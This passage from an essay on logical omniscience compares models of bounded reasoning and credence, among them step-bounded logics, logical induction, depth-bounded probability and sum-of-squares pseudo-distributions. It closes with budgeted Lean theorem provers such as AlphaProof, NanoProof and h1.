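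Reasoning then consists of attending to one part of a problem after another. In a second example, Moriarty's associate offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if this sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W)).

The sentence is a contradiction because its first part amounts to S, its last part amounts to W, and its middle part denies that both are true. At first Watson thinks it might well be true, and any credence above 0.05 makes the bet attractive. Then he considers "S and not W", and next "(S and not W) or S", which he sees is true exactly when S is. At each step, he updates all his credence functions on what he has learned. By the end they all assign the sentence credence 0, so he declines the bet.

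The model explains how an agent can buy a ticket on a sentence that she could refute if someone reminded her of the right facts. But Elga and Rayo assume Watson's first credence of 0.5, so their theory doesn't derive it either. They also admit that an access table with very specific situations could become a mere list of the agent's dispositions. Even their modest requirement may be too strong. They credit Dogramaci with the example of a poker player wondering whether the next card is an ace and whether it is a heart. If her credences in "ace", "heart" and "ace of hearts" are 4/52, 13/52 and 1/52, her credence in "ace or heart" has to be exactly 16/52. We would not normally call her irrational for missing this.

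### Schwarz on ignorance and access

Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience* (2026), agrees that the problem is one of access. He criticises models that merely allow uncertain credences in necessary truths, for example by adding impossible worlds. As a poor chess player, he might make a move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two. He knows that the opponent's bishop can move to the relevant square, that he would then have only two replies, and that each reply allows a checkmate. He finds it implausible that he gave credence to any particular impossible situation in which his move was safe, such as one where the bishop could not move, because he had all the information and failed to put it together.

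Schwarz thinks that fragmentation is also too crude. People can typically combine two or three relevant facts but not seven or eight, and the fragmentation models he knows do not account for this. A step budget can explain the limit. If each rule takes two premises, combining three facts needs at least two applications and combining eight needs at least seven, so an agent with a budget of 5 could combine three facts but not eight. Schwarz would probably not be satisfied with a step-bounded logic, though, since he warns against assuming that agents store information as sentences. He also notes that retrieval can fail for other reasons, such as poor indexing.

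His criticism seems right about models of human thought, because a credence of 0.5 in φ does not explain why the agent failed to see that φ is false. The criticism matters less for deciding whether to buy the ticket. If half of all such sentences are true, 0.5 is a useful number to act on, even if there is no intelligible situation in which the false half are true.

### Choosing what to compute

An agent with a few steps left before the offer expires must also decide how to use them. Berto and Jago object that the dynamic logic leaves out what agents should infer, and their objection is most pressing here. Skipper and Bjerring reply that nobody has to draw every inference she can, and they support this by comparing inference with gathering evidence. Someone who gathered all the evidence within reach would end up with a "massive pile of useless junk", and Skipper and Bjerring don't think formal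 epistemology has to specify which pieces to gather.

This is a reasonable reply to the idea of a general duty to infer, but it is less convincing for the ticket. If the agent can derive "not φ" in four steps and has five left, she should derive it and save her $3. In the logic, ⟨4⟩B(not φ) is true, but nothing favours this derivation over the others she could complete. Garrabrant and colleagues likewise admit that their logical inductor does not "think about what to think about".

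One solution is to treat thinking as an action and weigh its benefits against the time and other resources it uses. Thorstad, in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, argues that we should assess the process of inquiry as well as the beliefs it produces. A long calculation can be irrational, even for someone able to do it, if it takes time from more important things.

Suppose a calculation is sure to settle φ before the agent decides whether to buy the ticket. With credence 0.5, she expects to gain $2 by buying at once. If she calculates first, she will buy only if φ is true, so she expects 0.5 × $7 = $3.50, and the calculation is worth up to $1.50 to her. With credence 0.1, she would otherwise decline the ticket, so the calculation is worth 0.1 × $7 = 70 cents. It is worth the most, $2.10, at credence 0.3, where she would otherwise be indifferent between buying and declining. One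 answer to Savage's question about the remote digit of pi is therefore that an agent with credence 0.1 should compute the digit only if doing so costs her less than 70 cents.

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian report in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that I. J. Good distinguished perfect, "type I" rationality from "type II" rationality, which takes into account the resources that deliberation uses, and that he discussed chess programs as an application. Good called probability estimates that change with further analysis "evolving" and later "dynamic" probabilities. Suppose a player estimates that move A wins with probability 0.70 and move B with 0.65. She expects further analysis of B to change its estimate to either 0.80 or 0.50, with equal chances. She would then play B in the first case and A in the second, so analyzing B raises her average chance of winning to 0.75. She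 can weigh the extra 0.05 against the time the analysis would take from her clock. If the analysis could only move B to 0.60 or 0.69, she would play A either way, and the analysis would not improve her chance of winning.

*I Don't Want to Think about it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) generalises this with an agent who chooses a program instead of an action. Her payoff depends on the program's output and its complexity, such as its running time. In one example, she wins $1,000 for correctly saying whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for passing. Halpern and Pass expect many people without a computer to pass on all but simple numbers. Relying on a credence based on frequencies may earn much more than passing. If someone picks the number at random from those below 2⁴⁰, about 96% of which are not prime, answering "not prime" without any calculation earns about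 $925 on average.

The framework can also put a value on help with a calculation. Suppose a secret number between 1 and 1,000, worth $1,000,000, is locked in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits. The first 20 digits of the combination reveal nothing about the secret, so on the usual definition they have no value to the agent. But learning them cuts the number of combinations she has to try from about a trillion to about a million. Halpern and Pass count this information as valuable because it changes which programs can succeed with an acceptable amount of computation.

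Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, distinguish a tradition that penalizes agents for computation from one that only limits how much they can do. A step budget belongs to the second. Halpern and Pass can represent it as a penalty that is zero up to a certain number of steps and prohibitive beyond that.

To choose a program, the agent needs credences about how long each one takes and how often it is right, and both are matters of logic. Halpern and Pass therefore include impossible states, such as one in which a composite number is prime. According to the research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Good's time-limited estimates cannot obey the standard laws of probability, yet Halpern and Pass still use probabilities for the outputs of unfinished computations. Impossible states remove the contradiction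 but don't explain where the probabilities come from. Logical induction can't easily supply them because, according to the agenda, it gives no effective estimate of how much computation a task will need.

Deciding whether to calculate also creates a regress. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) acknowledges that calculating the probabilities can itself take substantial computation. An agent could therefore first consider whether the decision to calculate is worth deliberating about, and so on. Elga and Rayo, who treat the choice of what to attend to next as an ordinary choice by expected utility, concede that at some point the agent must simply pick an option. Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by having the designer, not the agent, find the best program that a given machine can run. This makes sense for computers, but the designer's problem can be very hard.

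### Learning which advice to follow

Oesterheld and colleagues ask how an agent should learn from many decisions. In each round she chooses from a finite set of options, estimates her reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each round and predicts its reward. The agent considers a class of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit, and counts as rational if she meets two conditions:

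1. She does not overestimate. In the long run, her average estimate does not exceed her average reward.
2. She has good reason to overrule any hypothesis that keeps predicting more than she does. If a hypothesis predicts a higher reward than her own estimate infinitely often, she must have tested it by following its recommendation in some rounds. Its record, the total reward in those rounds minus the total it predicted, must fall without limit over the rounds in which she overrules it.

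The $3 ticket fits this setting. In units of $10, she can either keep 0.3 or take a ticket that pays 1 or 0. Let the sentence in round t be "the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of pi is 1", and assume that half of these digits are 1 and she can't predict them better than chance.

One hypothesis always recommends keeping the money and predicts 0.3. It is always exactly right, so its record stays at 0. She can overrule it only finitely often, so her estimate must eventually be at least 0.3. Another hypothesis always recommends the ticket and predicts 0.49. Tickets pay 0.5 on average, so its record rises by about 1 for every hundred tests, and her estimate must eventually be at least 0.49. The same holds for predictions of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so in the limit her estimate must be at least 0.5. By the first condition she must also earn that much on average, which she can do only by buying the ticket in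 nearly every round. If the ticket cost $6, she would keep her money by similar reasoning.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses in each round. The highest bidder determines the choice and the estimate, pays its predicted reward, and receives the actual one. No hypothesis can bid more than it has, so one that keeps overestimating its rewards runs out of money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance that shrinks over time but whose total grows without limit, so even one with a bad record eventually gets another chance.

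A reasoner could use a logical inductor's credences to maximise expected utility, but this fails when the reward depends on what she chooses. Suppose option a₀ pays 0.5, and option a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀ on this problem and 0 otherwise. An agent who expects to choose a₀ will expect a₁ to pay more, but if she switches to a₁, she gets nothing. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* proposes a criterion based only on the rewards the agent actually receives. An agent who meets it gets 0 whenever she takes a₁, so she learns to take a₀ almost always. More generally, if a fast program can identify an option that guarantees a given reward in each round, she earns at least that much on average, so no bookmaker can keep taking money from her if she can safely decline the bets.

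The criterion also partly answers the question of what to compute. Each hypothesis can use its limited time differently, for example by searching for a short refutation of φ before recommending the ticket. If one approach works better than the others, the agent has to match its results on average. But the criterion does not penalize her for the computation, and it gives her no credence in φ that she could use for other purposes. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether they could strengthen the criterion to imply coherence.

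As with logical induction, the guarantee concerns the long run, and the agent need not bet sensibly "out-of-the-box". She also learns by trying advice that may be bad. This is harmless when each mistake costs $3 and another ticket is available tomorrow, but it would be a poor policy if a single wrong choice could ruin her, because a good average over later rounds doesn't help her if she never reaches them.

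## Can step bounds and probabilities be combined in one model?

An agent deciding whether to buy a $3 ticket on φ needs a credence in φ, which a step-bounded logic doesn't supply. She needs it now, when a logical inductor's guarantees may not yet apply. Several models combine credences with a bound on reasoning, but they differ in what they limit and how tightly the limit constrains the credences.

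### Credences over worlds that grow

Skipper and Bjerring have a logic of belief in which impossible worlds grow as the agent reasons, and they extend it to credences. The agent leaves open a finite set of worlds, some possible and some impossible, and gives them probabilities that sum to 1. Her credence in A, written Cr(A), is the total probability of the open worlds in which A is true. A is true in an impossible world when A is on that world's list.

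As before, the agent reasons for n steps by replacing each open world with an n-expansion, which may add sentences that the world's list n-entails. The new world has the same probability as the old one. The operators ⟨n⟩ ("after some n-step process") and [n] ("after every n-step process") can now precede statements about credences.

Let A be "it is raining" and B be "it is raining or snowing". The rules include disjunction introduction, which derives an "or" sentence from either of its halves, so A 1-entails B. Suppose the agent leaves four worlds open.

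| Probability | List before | List after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | A, B | A, B |
| 0.4 | A | A, B |
| 0.1 | not A, "it is snowing" | not A, "it is snowing", B |
| 0.2 | not A | not A |

At the start, Cr(A) is 0.7 and Cr(B) is 0.3, although B follows from A. One step of reasoning can raise Cr(B) to 0.8. The agent might instead add B to only one of the two lists, raising Cr(B) to 0.7 or 0.4, or do nothing, leaving it at 0.3.

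Skipper and Bjerring prove three theorems, each a weaker version of a classical law:

- n-preservation: if A n-entails B and Cr(A) = x, then ⟨n⟩(Cr(B) ≥ x).
- n-certainty: if the rules derive A from no premises within n steps, then ⟨n⟩(Cr(A) = 1).
- n-conditionality: if A n-entails B, then ⟨n⟩(Cr(B | A) = 1).

n-preservation holds because every list that contains A also n-entails B, so the agent can add B to all of these lists, whose total probability is x. In the example, this guarantees that she can reach a probability of at least 0.7 for B. She can reach 0.8 because the snowy world also 1-entails B.

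The conditional credence Cr(B | A) is the probability of the open worlds where both A and B are true, divided by the probability of those where A is true. In the example it rises from 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, to 1. The usual formula has the credence in "A and B" as its numerator, but a list can contain A and B as separate sentences without containing "A and B". No list in the table contains the conjunction, so the usual formula would give 0. Bayes' theorem still follows from the new definition, because the set of worlds where both sentences are true doesn't depend on their order.

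Some details need correcting. The theorems require sound rules if the agent leaves any possible world open, since a possible world never expands and an unsound rule could derive something false there. The definition also overlooks that two worlds can end up with the same list, as the first two in the table do, in which case their probabilities must be added. Skipper and Bjerring also claim that if a world has an n-expansion containing A and another containing B, it has an (n+1)-expansion containing "A and B". But in the two chains of conditionals, p5 and q5 are each five steps away, while "p5 and q5" is eleven steps away, so the bound should be 2n + 1.

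### Credences that further reasoning would change

Skipper and Bjerring remark that [n](Cr(A) = x) is true exactly when Cr(A) = x is, but only the left-to-right direction holds. The agent can always do nothing, so whatever holds after every process also holds now. The example shows that the other direction fails. Cr(B) = 0.3 is true now, but one step can raise the credence to 0.8, so [1](Cr(B) = 0.3) is false.

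The equivalence does hold for x = 1, because a credence of 1 can't rise, and so it holds for belief. For lower values, [n](Cr(A) = x) means that the agent's credence is x and no n steps of reasoning would change it. This makes the operator more useful than Skipper and Bjerring suggest. An agent about to bet on B at 0.3 would want to know if a moment's thought would raise its credence to 0.8. The corrected operator also weakens Berto and Jago's objection a little, since one could use it to state a norm against betting on credences that easy reasoning would change.

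### Credences that never fall

Reasoning in this model never lowers the agent's credence in a plain sentence (one that doesn't mention credences or reasoning). An impossible world's list only grows, a possible world stays the same, and each world passes on its whole probability. So every world that counted towards Cr(A) before a step still counts afterwards.

This causes trouble when the agent discovers a contradiction. Suppose she gives probability 0.6 to a world that lists p, p→q and "not q", and 0.4 to a world that lists only q. Her credences are 0.4 in q and 0.6 in "not q", which look coherent. She then applies modus ponens in the first world and adds q to its list. This raises Cr(q) to 1 but leaves Cr(not q) at 0.6, so the two sum to 1.6. Before reasoning, she would have paid at most $1 for two tickets, one that pays $1 if q is true and one that pays $1 if "not q" is true. Now she would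 pay $1.60 for the pair, which is certain to pay exactly $1.

The same thing happens with a digit of pi. Suppose the agent has ten open worlds, each with probability 0.1. Each lists the axioms of arithmetic and a different value for the 87,653rd digit. If the digit is a 7 and she can prove it in n steps, she can add "the digit is a 7" to every list. Her credence in 7 rises to 1, but her credence in each of the other nine digits stays at 0.1, whereas a person who had done the calculation would rule them out. Her credences then add up to 1.9.

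One repair is to discard a world once n steps reveal a contradiction on its list, then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. This gives the right answer in both examples but fails when every open world turns out to be contradictory. For example, if Mersenne was certain that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime and equally certain of the facts about multiplication that refute this, he would have no worlds left. The repair would need a rule for which beliefs to give up, which the model lacks.

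### Impossible worlds and the laws of probability

Credences that don't sum to 1 are a general feature of models with impossible worlds. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare four ways of avoiding omniscience. A syntactic model lists the sentences the agent knows. In an awareness model, she knows a sentence if it is true in every world she leaves open and she is aware of it. In a model of algorithmic knowledge, she knows the sentences to which her algorithm answers "yes". The fourth way is to use impossible worlds.

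Without probabilities, all four approaches are equally expressive. For any finite set of sentences, each has a model in which the agent knows exactly those sentences. The awareness approach needs a trick for this, a model in which the agent considers no worlds possible. Every sentence is then trivially true in all the worlds she considers possible, so her awareness alone determines what she knows.

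The trick no longer works once the agent has credences, because the probabilities of her open worlds must sum to 1, so there must be at least one. Halpern and Pucella prove that the awareness and impossible-worlds approaches are then no longer equivalent. All the worlds in an awareness model are possible, so the ordinary laws of probability hold. The probabilities of A and "not A" sum to 1, and logically equivalent sentences have the same probability, though the agent may not know that they do.

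If impossible worlds are allowed, the only law of probability that still holds is that each probability lies between 0 and 1. For example, we can give an agent credence 0.3 in rain and 0.8 in no rain by putting probability 0.3 on a world that lists both sentences, 0.5 on one that lists only "no rain", and 0.2 on one that lists neither. A similar construction works for any finite list of sentences and any credences between 0 and 1. So in Skipper and Bjerring's model, an agent's credences at a given moment are almost unconstrained, and the agent's logical competence is represented only by how those credences can change.

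Whether awareness or impossible worlds works better depends on the source of the uncertainty. In one of Halpern and Pucella's examples, Alice doesn't know whether some number is prime. An awareness model has to give "the number is prime" probability 0 or 1, because the number is prime in every possible world or in none. With impossible worlds, she can have a credence of 0.5. In another example, Alice wonders whether an eavesdropper, Eve, has decrypted a message. Awareness works well here because Alice is uncertain about an ordinary fact, even though it concerns Eve's computation, so she can give some probability to possible worlds in which Eve is aware of the contents and some to worlds in which Eve isn't.

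Halpern and Pucella also note that it is often unclear which impossible worlds to include. They suggest that an agent takes such worlds seriously because she doesn't look at them carefully. Skipper and Bjerring's expansions are one way to represent her looking more carefully.

### Bounding case distinctions instead of steps

Baldi and Hosni (2022), in *A Logic-Based Tractable Approximation of Probability*, do without impossible worlds and limit a different aspect of reasoning, which they illustrate with a puzzle by Hector Levesque. Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Over 80% of experimental subjects reportedly get this wrong, most of them by saying that there isn't enough information. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at the unmarried George, and if she isn't,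 the married Jack is looking at her.

The argument is short, but it requires the reasoner to consider two cases that go beyond the information she has. Baldi and Hosni use a family of logics, developed by Marcello D'Agostino and others, that limits how deeply she can nest such case distinctions.

At depth 0 she makes no case distinctions. She can use simple rules for "and", "or" and "not" as often as she likes, such as deriving ψ from "φ or ψ" and "not φ", or "φ or ψ" from φ. At depth k, a sentence φ follows from a set Γ if there is some β, taken from the sentences in Γ or φ or their parts, such that

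φ follows at depth k − 1 from Γ with β added, and also from Γ with "not β" added.

Each depth allows more conclusions than the one before. In the limit, the reasoner can derive everything that follows by classical propositional logic. For each fixed depth, a program can check in polynomial time whether a conclusion follows.

This measure ranks problems very differently from a step budget. If we read p→q as "not p or q", a reasoner at depth 0 can follow a chain of a million conditionals, because applying the rules adds no depth, but can't solve the puzzle about Anne, which takes only a few rule applications. The reasoner is therefore omniscient with respect to the depth-0 rules, and Skipper and Bjerring object to any model that replaces classical omniscience with omniscience in a weaker logic. Their objection applies here, but it has less force when a computer can quickly check whether something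 follows in the weaker logic. It has more force against the model as an account of people, who lose track in long chains.

### Belief and plausibility

To get credences, Baldi and Hosni start from the sentences whose probability the agent's information gives directly. Each has a mass, and the masses sum to 1. If she has no information, she has a single empty starting point with mass 1. Each further level of depth splits at least one of the current sentences, α, into two cases, "α and β" and "α and not β", and she divides α's mass between them. The sentences at the ends of the resulting tree are its leaves. For any sentence φ:

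- the belief B_k(φ) is the total mass of the leaves at depth k from which φ follows at depth 0, leaving out contradictory leaves
- the plausibility Pl_k(φ) is the total mass of the leaves from which "not φ" does not follow at depth 0.

Suppose an agent has no information. Every depth-0 rule needs a premise, so nothing follows at depth 0. The agent's belief in "p or not p" is therefore 0, and its plausibility is 1 because its negation doesn't follow either. At depth 1 the agent can split on p, giving mass x to p and 1 − x to "not p". "p or not p" then follows from each leaf by a single rule, so its belief is 1 whatever x is. If the agent instead splits on an unrelated sentence q, "p or not p" follows from neither leaf, and its belief stays at 0. Baldi and Hosni's theorems therefore assume maximal trees, which settle the sentence in question on as many leaves as any tree of that depth can.

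As the depth increases, belief in a sentence can only rise and plausibility can only fall. The beliefs in φ and "not φ" never sum to more than 1, because a leaf from which both follow is contradictory and has no mass. The sum can therefore err only by falling below 1, whereas in Skipper and Bjerring's model reasoning can push it above 1. Baldi and Hosni avoid that problem partly by assuming that no leaf contains a contradiction that the depth-0 rules miss. They do not address how to redistribute the mass when a deeper contradiction turns up.

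Daniel Ellsberg's urn problem illustrates belief under partial information. One third of the balls are red, and the rest are yellow or green in unknown proportion. At depth 0, the agent's belief is 1/3 in red, 2/3 in "yellow or green", and 0 in yellow and in green. At depth 1, she considers separately the cases where the drawn ball is yellow and where it is not, and divides the 2/3 between them. An even division gives 1/3 to each colour. Ordinary probability theory also allows this answer, but the depth-bounded model shows that the value for red comes from the agent's information, while the values for yellow and green come from how she chose to divide the 2/3.

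### Approximation and running time

Two theorems connect these beliefs with ordinary probabilities. Every probability function on the sentences of a language is the limit of beliefs B_k for some choice of splits and masses, starting from no information. If the language has m simple sentences, depth m is enough. The agent splits on each simple sentence in turn and gives each leaf the probability the function assigns to it. Conversely, if every leaf eventually settles every sentence and no leaf contains an undetected contradiction, the limits of the beliefs obey the laws of probability.

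Reaching the limit in this way is expensive, because the tree ends up with as many leaves as a truth table has rows. The benefit lies in stopping early. A standard problem in probabilistic logic asks whether any probability function satisfies a given list of linear constraints, such as "φ is at least twice as probable as ψ". The problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Baldi and Hosni prove that the corresponding problem for beliefs and plausibilities of a fixed depth k takes only polynomial time under two conditions:

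1. The agent splits only on sentences that occur in the constraints or are parts of them, and settles as many of these as she can.
2. She uses the same splits for every starting sentence. Otherwise the number of combinations would grow exponentially with the number of starting sentences.

A program can also find, in polynomial time, the narrowest range that the constraints allow for the belief and plausibility of a further sentence.

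This helps only when the depth is small. If the constraints contain s sentences and parts of sentences, the algorithm may have to try s to the power 2ᵏ − 1 sets of splits at depth k. With s = 100, that is a million sets at depth 2 and 10¹⁴ at depth 3. The algorithm also checks only for contradictions that the depth-0 rules reveal, because a complete check would be as hard as the problems the algorithm is meant to avoid. It can therefore accept beliefs about sentences that deeper reasoning would show to be contradictory.

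### How much to put on an undecided sentence

Both models restrict where probability can go, but neither determines how much an undecided sentence should get. When an agent in Baldi and Hosni's model splits on p without any information, she may give p any mass from 0 to 1. The theorem about approximating probability functions doesn't help, because it takes the probabilities as given and constructs the masses from them. In Skipper and Bjerring's model, the probabilities of the worlds are also an input. An agent could begin with credence 0.9 that a remote digit of pi is a 7, and no theorem in either paper would rule this out until she could work out the digit.

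The model still lacks a reason to prefer 0.1. Logical induction provides one in the long run, through traders who profit from bad prices. To determine a probability at a given moment, the model must also represent the kind of problem the sentence comes from.

### Sum-of-squares pseudo-distributions

Theoretical computer scientists have also considered this question. Windows on Theory's *Sum of Squares* (2014) lists as an open question whether it makes sense to assign a probability of 0.6 to an unknown x₁₇ being 1 when a formula already determines x₁₇. The sum-of-squares method partly answers this by bounding the proofs that an observer's expectations must respect.

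The method turns a problem into polynomial equations and inequalities. Squares are never negative, so one can prove that a quantity is at least 0 by using the problem's equations to write it as a sum of squares. The degree of the proof is the highest degree of the polynomials in it. For example, ab has degree 2 and a²b² has degree 4.

Suppose three people vote yes (+1) or no (−1), and somebody claims that their votes a, b and c cancel out, so that a + b + c = 0. This is impossible, since three odd numbers can't sum to 0. But an observer limited to degree 2 can hold expectations that fit the claim. She expects each vote to average 0 and each of the products ab, bc and ca to average −1/2. The square of a + b + c then has an expected value of 3 − 3 = 0, as it should. If p = r + sa + tb + uc for any numbers r, s, t and u, the expected value of p² is

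r² + ½[(s − t)² + (s − u)² + (t − u)²],

which is never negative. No test of degree 2 can find anything wrong with her expectations.

At degree 4 there is such a test. Because a², b² and c² all equal 1,

1 + ab + bc + ca = ¼(1 + ab + bc + ca)².

The left side is therefore a square, so its expected value can't be negative. The degree-2 observer's expectations make it 1 − 3/2 = −1/2, so an observer who must respect proofs of degree 4 can't hold them. The degree-2 observer gives each pair of voters a 1/4 chance of agreeing, for a total of 3/4, but the total should be at least 1 because at least one pair must agree in any vote of three people.

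Expectations like hers form a pseudo-distribution. A degree-d pseudo-distribution gives an expected value to every polynomial of degree at most d. These values add up in the usual way, satisfy the equations of the problem, and are never negative for the square of a polynomial of degree at most d/2. *Private graphon estimation via sum-of-squares* (2024) describes pseudo-distributions as generalised probability distributions that can have negative weights as long as they pass certain low-degree tests. In the voting example, the observer's expectations correspond to a weight of −1/16 on each of the two unanimous votes and 3/16 on each of the other six. She doesn't notice the negative weights because she considers at most two votes at a time.

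*Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) describes proofs and pseudo-distributions as dual to each other. If an inequality has a proof of degree d, it holds in expectation for every degree-d pseudo-distribution that meets the premises. So the observer, unlike a logical inductor, immediately respects everything her bounded proof system can derive.

The degree also governs the computation time. *Robustly Learning Mixtures of k Arbitrary Gaussians* (2020) cites an algorithm that, given m satisfiable constraints on n unknowns, finds a pseudo-distribution of degree ℓ that approximately satisfies them. Its running time is (n + m) raised to a power proportional to ℓ.

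### Calibrated guesses about a hidden clique

Many pseudo-distributions usually satisfy the required conditions. *A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem* (Barak, Hopkins and colleagues, 2016) adds a condition that nearly settles which one to use. The problem starts with n points, and a coin toss for each pair decides whether to join them. Someone then picks ω points and joins every pair among them, which makes them a clique. An observer sees the result and has to say how likely it is that point 17 belongs to the clique.

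With a million points and a clique of 200, the picture almost certainly determines whether point 17 is in the clique, because the largest clique that arises by chance has only about 40 members. An unlimited reasoner would therefore answer 0 or 1. But the known fast algorithms find the clique only when its size is at least roughly proportional to the square root of n, which here is 1,000. A sensible first guess for a bounded observer is ω/n, or 0.0002. She can improve on it by counting the points joined to point 17, since a member of the clique has on average about 100 more neighbours than a non-member. A high count should raise her credence only slightly, because chance alone typically moves the count by about 500.

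Barak and colleagues turn this into a condition they call pseudo-calibration. For any low-degree polynomial in the picture and the clique, the observer's expectation, averaged over random pictures without a planted clique, must equal the polynomial's true average over pictures with one. They compare against pictures without a planted clique because they assume that the observer can't tell the two kinds apart. This condition essentially determines the pseudo-distribution. It also makes the observer handle weak evidence correctly. For example, learning that one point is outside the clique makes its neighbours slightly less likely to be inside. Earlier constructions enforced only strict rules, such as that two unjoined points can't both be members, and they fail pseudo-calibration even at degree 4.

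The main theorem states that, with high probability, a random picture with no planted clique still has a degree-d pseudo-distribution over cliques of size ω, as long as ω is at most

n to the power ½ − c√(d / log n),

where c is a constant. If d grows more slowly than log n, this is close to the square root of n. The bounded observer can therefore hold consistent expectations about the members of a clique that doesn't exist and is far larger than any in the picture. Barak and colleagues don't calculate c, so the theorem gives no definite figure for a million points.

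Pseudo-calibration resembles what a logical inductor achieves on unpredictable sentences, since both produce credences that are right on average according to every test of a limited kind. The inductor's tests are fast betting strategies, which it passes only in the limit, whereas the pseudo-calibrated observer passes, for a problem of a given size, every test that is a low-degree polynomial.

### Limits of the degree bound

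Degree doesn't measure computation in general. Barak and colleagues point out that the observer's probabilities capture the inferences of one restricted proof system, and perhaps not everything a bounded observer could infer. In the 3XOR problem, each equation involves three yes-or-no unknowns and fixes whether an odd or even number of them are "yes". A large random system with many more equations than unknowns almost certainly has no solution, and a computer can quickly confirm this by eliminating the unknowns one at a time. Yet Dima Grigoriev constructed low-degree pseudo-distributions under which such systems appear solvable. So the degree depends on the proof method, just as the number of steps in a step-bounded logic depends on its rules.

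Graded credences add little in the 3XOR problem. Calibrating a pseudo-distribution to solvable random systems reproduces Grigoriev's construction, in which the value of any product of a few unknowns is either completely fixed by a simple derivation or completely open. The observer's credences then contain little more than a list of what she can derive. Graded credences are more useful in the clique problem, where every point carries a little evidence about every other, because they can reflect evidence that falls short of a derivation.

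Calibration also requires a known source of problems. The observer can assign a probability of 0.0002 because she knows how the picture was made. Nobody drew Goldbach's conjecture at random from a specified collection, so pseudo-calibration cannot assign it a credence until someone chooses a collection of similar conjectures. Different choices could give different credences.

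## What does each approach capture about AI systems that work under compute budgets?

Of the AI systems now in use, programs that search for proofs under a fixed limit come closest to the agent of a step-bounded logic. Many of them work in Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step, so nobody has to trust whatever wrote the proof. A run ends when the prover proves the statement, proves its negation, or runs out of budget. In the first two cases, the axioms n-entail the result, and we can read n off the finished proof. In the third, we know only that this search found neither proof.

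### Searching for a proof in Lean

AlphaProof is the best-known prover of this kind. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that it and a geometry program had together solved four of the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and published AlphaProof's method in *Nature* in 2025. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a much smaller prover built from open data. The prover's search closely follows AlphaProof's, so the paper's description explains how both work.

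The search starts from the statement to be proved, called the goal, and applies tactics. A tactic is a Lean command that replaces a goal with zero or more new goals that together imply it. For example, induction replaces a claim about every natural number with two goals, proving the claim for 0 and proving that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. The prover needs only one working tactic for each goal, but it must then prove every new goal that tactic creates.

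A single neural network acts as both "actor" and "critic". The actor proposes tactics, and the critic estimates how far a goal is from being proved. In each iteration, the prover picks a promising goal, runs the actor's tactics in Lean, discards any that Lean rejects, and uses the results to update its estimates for earlier goals. The budget is set as a number of iterations.

This budget differs from n in two ways. First, one tactic can stand for many elementary inferences. Lean's linarith can prove a simple inequality in one step, so the number of steps depends on the available tactics, just as n depends on the rule set R. Second, the budget includes failed attempts. *Direct Optimization of Generators for Search in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) counts each tactic a model proposes, together with Lean's check of it, as one unit. Its test set has 458 theorems with known proofs of two to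 five steps. If those steps are taken as the rules, a step-bounded agent with n = 5 can reach all 458 by definition. A prover with five attempts could complete a five-step proof only if its first attempt at every step were correct.

A prover can also waste its budget. In one of Kripner and Straka's runs, 18% of otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal the prover was already trying to prove. The actor also often proposed the same tactic more than once. Forcing it to vary the first token of its proposals raised the success rate by 2 percentage points at a budget of 16 iterations. Step-bounded logic doesn't represent such gains, because it covers only whether a short derivation exists.

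With 512 iterations per attempt and 16 attempts per problem, NanoProof solved 50.8% of the test problems in MiniF2F, a collection of olympiad and undergraduate problems. Kripner and Straka report that a much larger system, Seed-Prover, reaches 99.6%. So proofs exist for nearly all the problems on which NanoProof ran out of budget.

### How success grows with spending

*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system and gives figures on its search effort. A general-purpose language model gets a Lean file to edit and tools for searching Lean's library. Lean reports errors after every edit. When the model submits a proof, a separate program checks it. If the check fails, the model summarises its progress and continues from its notes until it succeeds or reaches a spending cap.

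One test uses 100 research conjectures that mathematicians have already settled. AlphaProof's published score is 50. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model, h1 matches this score for less than an estimated $0.30 per problem and solves 64 at $4.89. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it solves 66 at a cap of $25 and 73 at $150. Returns diminish quickly, since raising the cap sixfold added only seven solutions.

These figures also give a credence. Gemini solved seven of the 34 problems it had not solved at $25 by the time it had spent $150. Someone watching a run on a similar problem reach $25 without a proof could therefore reasonably have a credence of about 0.2 that it will succeed by $150. This credence is available today and, like the pseudo-calibrated observer's credences about the hidden clique, comes from a known collection of problems. It would be too high for conjectures that nobody has settled,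 since h1 settled only eight of 236 open targets.

Moalla and colleagues criticize other researchers for comparing provers by number of attempts, since one prover's attempt allows 16 revisions of a proof plan and another's allows 50 rounds of work. They prefer to compare costs in dollars, but this measure is also imperfect, because a price cut lets a prover solve more problems on the same budget without changing how it reasons. Rankings can also depend on the tools. On 100 competition problems, Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 in one simple setup but better in h1 at the same budget. We would expect this from step-bounded logics, where a budget has a definite meaning only relative to a set of rules.

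*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) introduced the AlphaProof Nexus system. On five open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, one long h1 attempt did better than three separate attempts by that system's basic agent, and it cost less per success. The chain of ten conditionals suggests a partial explanation. An agent with a budget of 5 that starts afresh each time never reaches p10, however often it tries, but one that keeps its conclusions gets there in the second round.

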